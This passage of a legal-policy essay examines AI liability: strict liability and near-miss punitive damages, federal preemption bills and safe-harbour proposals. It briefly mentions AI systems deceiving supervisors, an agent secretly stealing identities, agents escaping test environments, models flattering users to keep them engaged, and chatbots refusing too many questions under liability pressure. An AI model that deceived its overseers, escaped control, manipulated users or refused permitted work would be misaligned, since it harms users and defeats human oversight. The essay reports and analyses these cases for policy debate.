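The arrangement barely works, because the extra award takes nearly everything the company has. If the precaution lowered the chance of small failures by only 0.2 percentage points, the award would have to be $47.5 billion, which the company could not pay. Weil accepts this limit. He calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can address harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but if there are only 10, they probably cannot deter the most extreme risks. The scheme would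 add no incentive to take a precaution that prevents catastrophes but not small failures.

The Supreme Court has held that the Constitution's due process guarantee limits punitive damages, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) it said that few awards above a single-digit multiple of compensatory damages would be acceptable. The multiple in Weil's drug trial is 200. Weil acknowledges that courts are reluctant to approve high multiples, though he says some precedents support them. Punitive damages also normally require malice or recklessness. State courts or legislatures could drop that requirement, as he recommends, but they cannot waive the constitutional limit on the size of awards.

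Jurors would also have to put a figure on a catastrophe that never happened. Weil fairly replies that regulators must make the same estimate before any system has failed. But a regulator can require a test or a safeguard based on a rough sense of the danger. A jury has to name a sum, and a tenfold error in the probability means a tenfold error in the award.

### The nuclear comparison

In *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, Henson (2024) also wants strict liability for some uses of AI, but she would cap it. Courts usually decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous by weighing six factors from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*: how likely harm is, how serious it would be, whether reasonable care could remove the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits its location, and whether its value outweighs its dangers. For AI, Henson would replace the factors on location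 and common use with a test of whether the developer could have foreseen the harm even with reasonable care. If the developer could not have foreseen it, a court could impose strict liability on that factor alone.

Her main example is software that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted need from past spending, and because less had been spent on Black patients, it passed over some who were sicker than the white patients it selected. She thinks the tool meets three of the six traditional factors. But she concedes that a court might find this harm foreseeable, since spending is an obviously flawed measure of need, and then ordinary negligence would be enough. Her other example fits strict liability better. Researchers found that AI systems could identify patients' race from medical scans, but could not explain how the systems did it. A diagnostic tool that did this and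 misdiagnosed Black patients more often could cause harm that even careful designers had no reason to expect.

Weil's version of the rule would cover only foreseeable harms that arise from what makes the activity dangerous. A developer that had never imagined a particular failure would therefore be worse off under Henson's proposal.

They also disagree about who should bear the largest losses. Henson would borrow from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs nuclear accidents. Each reactor's operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the policy covers, all operators contribute up to a fixed amount, for a total of more than $13 billion. After a serious accident, operators also give up their usual legal defences, so victims need to prove only causation and loss. Three Mile Island, the worst US accident, led to $71 million in liability, and no accident has exhausted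 the operator's private insurance.

Weil rejects this model because a cap leaves the public bearing the risk of the worst disasters, the ones he most wants developers to worry about. He adds that engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI safe. His objection is sound if the aim is deterrence. But Henson cares more about paying victims quickly, and a guaranteed fund would do that better than a large judgment against an insolvent company.

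### Ramakrishnan's objections

Ramakrishnan, who prefers negligence, argues that strict liability would make developers pay for all the harm their models cause, even though developers collect only part of the benefit. He imagines a lawyer who tells a chatbot he is researching AI liability, asks it hypothetical questions about suicide, and uses the answers to kill himself. Under strict liability the developer would have to pay, although it may have had no reason to refuse him. Developers would respond by making their chatbots refuse too many questions, including ones about safe doses of common medicines.

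Weil responds that governments should reward the benefits separately, through grants, tax credits or prizes. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy leaves the company with the same reason to refuse each risky question. Only a subsidy tied to particular answers would change that, and no legislature could run one. This seems right for chatbots, because the company decides what to answer millions of times a day.

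His second objection concerns misuse. A model that teaches programming very well will occasionally teach a future hacker, and he doubts that any court would make the developer pay for the hacking on that basis alone. Supporters of strict liability can limit it to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. But courts generally apply the doctrine to people who use dangerous things, not those who sell them, and the newer *Restatement (Third)* excludes any activity in common use. Many capabilities are also hard to classify. A model that finds software weaknesses helps both network defenders and attackers, so deciding whether the developer should have released it means weighing risks against benefits, as courts already do in negligence cases.

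Ramakrishnan bases a third argument on insolvency, and the invented company can illustrate it. Suppose its precaution lowers the yearly chance of disaster from 0.3% to 0.2%. Under strict liability, expected liability falls from $15 million to $10 million, so the company still saves only $5 million and does not take the precaution, which costs $10 million. Under negligence, a company that has taken reasonable care owes nothing. If a court would treat the precaution as part of reasonable care, taking it saves the company the whole $15 million in expected liability, so the company takes it.

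This works only if the court recognises the precaution. Weil thinks courts will recognise only well-established precautions. If so, negligence gives a developer little reason to invent new ones. He would also say that near-miss damages and compulsory insurance deal with insolvency. But he proposes near-miss damages for negligence cases too, so a legislature could adopt them without strict liability.

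The two also disagree about how narrow negligence is. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that negligence cannot reach harm from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent", because no available precaution would have stopped it. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing such a model can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court has said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer who told a jury that it could not control its model, and released it anyway, would invite punitive damages.

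The 2024 Lawfare article suggested that strict liability might remove a company's incentive to avoid studying its own risks, since a plaintiff would no longer need to prove carelessness. Ramakrishnan is now more sceptical and thinks it would help only partly, because evidence of fault would still increase punitive damages. Weil's near-miss awards could make the problem worse, because a company's internal estimate of the chance of catastrophe would be a plaintiff's best evidence.

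### What the chatbot suits can prove

The chatbot suits offer some evidence on whether victims need strict liability. The Raines' complaint alleges that OpenAI moved up GPT-4o's launch to beat a Google release by one day and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. A strict liability claim would not require these allegations, but Ramakrishnan takes them as a sign that injured people will look for proof of carelessness anyway, partly because it can increase their damages. If the allegations are true, the families have a negligence case and do not need to argue that building a chatbot should carry strict liability, as keeping a tiger does.

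Ramakrishnan also searched for an AI developer that had defended itself by saying it could not have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. He found none, because developers instead said they had taken reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did in its answer to the Raines. This supports his view that developers will not openly claim to be helpless. But the argument that they took reasonable precautions resembles the defence that worries Weil, in which a company escapes liability because it did what was customary. No chatbot case has yet shown whether a jury would accept such a defence.

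The suits are a poor test of Weil's larger argument because most of them concern an AI system's users rather than third parties. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, says that markets offer users some protection, since they can switch to a competitor, but offer third parties none. The market clearly did little for Sewell Setzer, a child whose mother did not know the danger, and Weil accepts that market pressure is weak when harm is hard to detect. Still, a company can identify its users, set age limits and watch for signs of distress. It has no such contact with the people a stolen or malfunctioning model might injure.

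A chatbot suicide is also hard to present as a near miss for a catastrophe. Weil's imaginary trial system deceives its supervisors in pursuit of a goal, and a more capable system might do the same with worse results. The characters in *Garcia* allegedly did roughly what the company had built them to do, which was to keep a user talking. Many more such deaths would be terrible, but they would not amount to the sudden, uninsurable disaster that Weil's punitive damages are meant to account for.

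### Bills in Congress and Rhode Island

Most of these proposals would be easier to achieve by statute. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. Durbin presented it as a response to chatbots that companies had designed "to protect their own bottom line", according to Hawley's office in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. The bill would create a federal product liability claim and classify AI systems as products. Its broad definition of these systems includes software that can make or facilitate "predictions, recommendations, actions, or decisions". ChatGPT would almost certainly qualify, so OpenAI could not defeat a claim under the act by calling ChatGPT a service.

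The bill is less strict than this may suggest. According to PolicyRisk's bill tracker, *AI LEAD Act*, a claimant could win by proving that the developer failed to take reasonable care in design, gave inadequate warnings or instructions, broke an express warranty, or sold a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. The design claim is essentially a negligence claim. Only the last claim is strict, and it still requires a defect. Under Weil's rule, by contrast, a developer would pay for a disaster even if nobody could identify anything wrong with the product. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* notes that companies that merely deploy someone else's system would be liable if they substantially modified or intentionally misused it.

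Victims and the Attorney General would have four years to sue, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. The bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even over earlier harm. This would help families who have not yet sued, though the National Law Review says it could raise due process concerns. The bill was still in the Senate Judiciary Committee in mid-2026 and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

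A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, Senate Bill 358, is closer to his ideas. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable business, and it secretly steals people's identities to raise money. Under the bill, a victim could hold the developer liable without showing what it did wrong, as long as the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human did it and neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended or could have foreseen it. Where a tort depends on state of mind, the court would presume that the system had the state of mind the court would infer in a person. The bill covers only people who were not using the system, so it would not have helped Megan Garcia.

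In *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas criticises both the Rhode Island bill and reliance on the courts. He calls *Garcia* "unquestionably warranted" but worries about such suits becoming the usual way of setting rules for AI. He argues that judges without technical training could accidentally shape the industry while people are still working out what to expect of the technology. He also warns that small developers could not afford lawyers to follow dozens of state laws, and that companies might produce paperwork instead of safer systems. He would rather Congress set uniform rules.

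Weil draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. Experts disagree enormously about how dangerous AI is, and a regulator has to decide that before it can write a rule, while a court can wait for an injury and make the developer pay for it. He adds that strict liability gives a company nothing to comply with, so it could not produce fifty different sets of requirements. This answers the worry about paperwork better than the worry about judges, because judges would still have to decide what caused an injury and, under his scheme, how close it came to a catastrophe.

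### A suit to stop development

In November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and three other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. They sought a more drastic remedy, a halt to further development of the most advanced models. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies on California's law against unfair business practices rather than on tort law. It opens with the companies' own warnings and a series of incidents, including the escape of hundreds of AI agents from OpenAI's test environments in July, rather than with an injured client.

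Weil wanted courts to punish near misses, and some of these incidents look like good candidates. His approach requires a plaintiff who has suffered enough harm to sue, and it lets the company continue if it can pay the damages. The Public Citizen plaintiffs want a judge to act before a disaster, which avoids the problem of insolvency but makes Frazier's concern about expertise more serious, because a mistaken injunction could stop the work of five companies. If a jury is wrong about Adam Raine's death, OpenAI loses money that it may recover on appeal.

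The two approaches may differ less in practice. Weil wants legislatures to require liability insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy its model if it found neither an insurer nor investors to cover the risk. The complaint quotes a securities filing from that same month in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. If that is correct, requiring insurance against the full loss would keep the most dangerous models off the market, just as an injunction would.

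## Safe harbours and federal preemption: who may set the rules

Nearly all the claims against Character.AI and OpenAI arise under state law, so Congress could end them without anyone deciding whether a chatbot caused a death. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so it can displace state law, which lawyers call preemption. If a federal statute had preempted Megan Garcia's claims, Judge Conway would have had to dismiss them even if every allegation was true.

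In express preemption, a federal statute explicitly bars states from regulating some subject. Conflict preemption applies even without such language, when a company cannot obey both federal and state law or when the state law would obstruct what Congress set out to do. Many statutes also contain a savings clause, which preserves specified kinds of state law, often including tort claims.

### How wording decides a case

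A catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery while a doctor was using it to widen the vessel. The Food and Drug Administration had approved that model, and a federal statute barred states from imposing any "requirement" on such devices that differed from the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled against Riegel's side, holding that a tort duty is a requirement because a jury that finds a design defective is in effect demanding a different one.

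In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Court reached the opposite result. A boat's propeller had killed a woman, and her husband argued that the motor should have had a guard. The federal boating statute barred states from enforcing "a law or regulation" on boat equipment that differed from federal rules. The Court unanimously read those words as covering statutes and regulations but not judge-made common-law duties, partly because a savings clause preserved common-law liability.

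A savings clause does not always protect a state tort suit from preemption. Alexis Geier hit a tree in a 1987 Honda that had no airbag. Under the savings clause in the car safety statute, meeting a federal standard "does not exempt" a manufacturer from common-law liability, and in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Supreme Court agreed that this kept her suit outside the statute's express preemption clause. She still lost, five to four, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, and a verdict requiring airbags would have frustrated that choice. An amendment drafted in May 2026 for the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026) would change "does not exempt" in the savings clause to "exempts" for suits that fault a carmaker for not exceeding the federal standard.

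In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld a jury award to a musician who lost her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug, although the FDA had approved the drug's label. Congress had never enacted an express preemption clause for prescription drugs, and the maker could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the agency. The contrast with *Riegel* matters for Sharkey's model because plaintiffs can still bring most suits over what the regulator missed when the product is a drug, but not when it is a device that went through full federal approval.

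### Attempts to override the states in 2025

On 22 May 2025, two days after Conway signed her order in *Garcia*, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation" regulating AI systems. The phrase is close to the one in *Sprietsma*, and the bill also exempted general laws that treated AI like comparable technology. Garcia's negligence claim would therefore probably have survived, but a state statute written specifically for companion chatbots probably would not have.

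The Senate tied the ban to federal broadband money. According to the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, the ambiguous wording probably put the whole $42.5 billion broadband programme at risk. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, co-sponsored a compromise that shortened the ban to five years, then turned against it because it could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". In July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

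Supporters of federal preemption tried again in autumn 2025, using the annual defence bill. State attorneys general from both parties objected in a letter, citing "delusional generative AI outputs" and AI tools "engaging children in highly inappropriate ways" (JURIST, *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation*, 2025). In early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*, 2025). Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) called this the White House's second major defeat of the year on AI in Congress and reported that an executive order was back under consideration.

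On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed White House officials to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt conflicting state rules, though not state child-safety laws.

The order could not by itself end a suit like *Garcia*. Under the Constitution, federal statutes and agency regulations authorized by Congress can override state law, but an executive order mainly directs the president's own officials. The task force can ask a judge to strike down a state statute, but it needs a ground in the Constitution or an existing federal statute. Ordinary negligence law would be an odd target, since judges developed it long before AI and apply it to everyone.

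The White House released a four-page framework in March 2026 that called for broad preemption and opposed "open-ended liability" for AI firms, according to Roll Call's *White House AI framework calls for preemption of state laws* (2026). The framework would leave in place child-safety laws, consumer protection laws and laws of general applicability, as Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework* explains. Most tort law is generally applicable, so Bergman's suits look safe from preemption, but the opposition to open-ended liability suggests they may not be. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* describes the framework as a non-binding list of recommendations, and only the wording of an actual statute could settle whether the suits could proceed.

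### The FRONTIER Act and a claim like Garcia's

The most developed proposal in the House began as part of a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would have restricted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July 2026 the two and several colleagues introduced part of it separately as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its preemption clause has no end date, but it covers only what developers disclose about catastrophic risks, how outsiders audit their handling of those risks, and how developers report safety incidents.

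Within those subjects, no state could adopt or enforce "any law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that places new substantive obligations on AI developers. This list is broader than the one in *Sprietsma*, and it includes "requirement", the word that led the Supreme Court to hold Riegel's claims preempted. A court could well decide that the list covers tort duties.

Garcia's design claim would still survive. She objected to a missing age check and to characters that posed as human. Neither has much to do with catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. She relied on an old legal duty, and the bill exempts generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. It also exempts laws protecting minors from AI, including rules on content promoting self-harm, age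 verification and parental controls. Bergman's adult clients could not use the exemption for minors, but they would seldom need it.

Under *Geier*, a company can argue conflict preemption even where a savings clause applies. But it would have to identify a federal policy that the family's claim obstructed, and the bill does not assign regulators any task concerning how a chatbot talks to a lonely teenager.

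Weil is interested in the harder cases. Suppose a model helps someone build a weapon that kills hundreds of people, and the victims sue because the developer never warned the public about that capability. Their claim would in effect require disclosure about a catastrophic risk, the first of the three preempted subjects. They would have to argue that negligence law is generally applicable and that the duty is not new. If a federally licensed verifier had judged the developer's precautions adequate, the developer could also argue, as Honda did, that a jury should not upset a balance struck under federal law. The July text therefore creates real doubt about whether suits over a disaster could succeed, though it has little effect on the chatbot suits.

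The preemption clause protects any company that builds an AI model, but the bill's main duties apply only to large developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A smaller company would be exempt from some state rules while having far fewer duties under the bill.

According to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, the bill was still pending in House committees. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November 2026 and promised the full text later. Small wording changes in that text could alter the analysis above.

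### Other bills and the bargaining over children

A Senate proposal may go further. John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would make developers of the most advanced models design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The bill would let the government block unsafe releases and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By mid-September the negotiators had published no text, so it was unclear whether "state AI laws" would include tort claims, or whether injured people could sue over a breach of the new federal duty. If only the government could enforce that duty, preemption might leave them with no legal remedy.

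Durbin and Hawley's AI LEAD Act, by contrast, would override state law only where the two conflict, and it would let states adopt stronger protections. A family could bring a federal product liability claim under the Act without automatically giving up claims under state law.

Blackburn has tried to trade some preemption for child-safety law. Her office said the package would include the Kids Online Safety Act and age verification but no "blanket preemption of all laws regulating AI or child safety", according to IAPP's *The plan to trade kids safety rules for AI preemption*. The House and Senate disagree about the child-safety provisions. In June 2026 a House committee unveiled the KIDS Act, whose version of the Kids Online Safety Act omits the duty of care central to the Senate's version. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reports that Blackburn objected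 that companies would "maintain the status quo" without that duty, and that children's safety groups are uneasy about preempting state laws.

Bergman supports the Kids Online Safety Act, but the bill has become something to trade for limits on the state law his firm relies on. A deal that dropped the bill's duty of care and preempted state claims would be worse for his clients than no deal. All these bills, like the AI LEAD Act, will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first.

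### The deaths and the patchwork

Garcia described her son's death to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in September 2025. Hawley chaired the hearing, and Adam Raine's father also testified. Hawley and Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act later that month. When Congress dropped preemption from the defence bill in December, Hawley called it "a terrible provision", according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* lists child-safety groups first in the coalition that defeated the provision, which also included AI safety advocates and politicians as far apart as Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders.

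Meetali Jain believes the *Garcia* suit led Character.AI to bar minors, and opponents of preemption can also cite this as a reason to preserve state claims. But the chatbot deaths are a better argument against a blanket moratorium than against the FRONTIER Act, because the Act expressly protects the kind of state law that might have helped Sewell Setzer.

Supporters of preemption answer that a company cannot build one product for fifty sets of rules. "We need one national policy", the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said in Fox News' *White House unveils its first federal AI framework*. In the same article, the White House adviser David Sacks warned that America could lose its lead in AI because of the growing patchwork of state rules. Obernolte and Trahan make a less commercial case, that people in every state need the same protection. "Risks created by AI don't stop at state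 lines", they write in an article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

This argument is persuasive about statutes, because two states could easily require audits in incompatible formats without making anyone safer. It is less persuasive about verdicts, because carmakers and toymakers have long sold the same product nationwide under fifty states' tort law. Still, a company that runs the same chatbot everywhere may have to design it to satisfy the least forgiving jury, even though no legislature chose that standard.

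### Ball's safe harbour

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, turned that last point into a case for limiting tort law. In an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, he says Google should pay the neighbours if one of its data centres explodes through mismanagement, and xAI should be liable if a model it is testing internally escapes and starts defrauding people. But he objects to holding a developer responsible for what its customers do. He expects AI to become a foundation for most economic activity, as electricity did, and he says American law has shielded the providers of such technologies from most tort liability for their users' misuse.

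Ball imagines a startup that builds a sales agent on another company's model. A struggling business buys the agent and instructs it to be more aggressive, and the agent defames a competitor. Any of the three companies might be at fault, but Ball expects the competitor to sue whichever has the most money, usually the model's developer. At trial the developer would have to admit that it cannot fully predict its model and that it had published a document describing the dangers. The jurors would see an injured person in front of them, but not the millions of people who each benefit a little from the technology. If the developer lost, one judge's opinion would influence the whole industry without the approval of any voter or elected official, and Ball writes that tort law "was never intended to be a policymaking instrument".

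He somewhat overstates the power of a single opinion. Conway's order binds no other court, and a legislature can usually change a common-law rule. His point about juries is stronger, and it applies to any technology whose benefits are spread across many people while its victims are easy to see.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a safe harbour, which would protect companies from liability if they met stated conditions. A legislature would let the government authorise and oversee private bodies that set and check safety standards. The government could authorise several, which would compete over cost, technical standards and methods of checking. If a developer chose to join one and the body certified that it had met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be protected from tort liability for its users' misuse of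 its models. A developer that stayed out would face ordinary tort law. Because membership would be optional, a body that became too burdensome would lose members.

Competition could also push the standards down, because developers would prefer the most lenient body. Ball's safeguards against this depend on government officials recognising a lax certifier, but he favours private bodies partly because he doubts that government can keep up with the technology.

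The FRONTIER Act also relies on licensed private verifiers, but it would give them an immunity that it would not give developers. Verifiers could be sued over a catastrophe only if they had committed wilful misconduct.

Ball's shield would probably not cover most of Bergman's claims. Sewell Setzer used the app roughly as its makers intended, and Ball would leave companies liable for their own misconduct. But a statute would have to define misuse, and in its answer to the Raines' suit, OpenAI blamed their son's death partly on his misuse of ChatGPT. If breaking the terms of service counted as misuse, a certified company could write terms that barred distressed teenagers from discussing suicide and then claim the shield when one did.

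The shield fits better where a user has hurt someone else. In the suit over the Florida State University shooting, the bereaved families blame OpenAI for what a gunman did. A certified developer would have a good argument that this was customer misuse, and the families would answer that the company's own carelessness contributed. Ball's distinction between a company's misconduct and its customers' is hardest to apply in cases like this, because a plaintiff can nearly always describe a failure to prevent misuse as the company's own misconduct.

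### The attorneys general

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. The eight October suits share lawyers and long identical passages, but each state filed in its own courts. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states mainly allege that OpenAI told parents and the public its products were safe when they were not. The states cite the age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app, safety testing that they consider inadequate, and models that flattered users and imitated human emotion to keep them engaged. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa has a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents.

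A state that accuses a company of deceiving consumers usually doesn't have to prove that the deception caused a particular death. The need to prove this is what makes a family's case so difficult. The state can seek penalties and a court order that changes the company's conduct, though neither compensates a family for its loss.

These suits depend on state law as much as Bergman's do. Ball's safe harbour would not affect them, since it covers only tort liability and expressly excludes consumer protection statutes. The FRONTIER Act would probably not preempt the claims about children and false advertising. Iowa's count about testing is more likely to be preempted, because the bill lets states apply consumer protection law to companies that deploy AI only if this imposes no substantive obligations on how developers train, evaluate or release their models. Iowa would have to rely instead on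 the exception for generally applicable laws, and OpenAI could reply that a court order changing how it tests its agents would be a new obligation, whatever statute it was based on.
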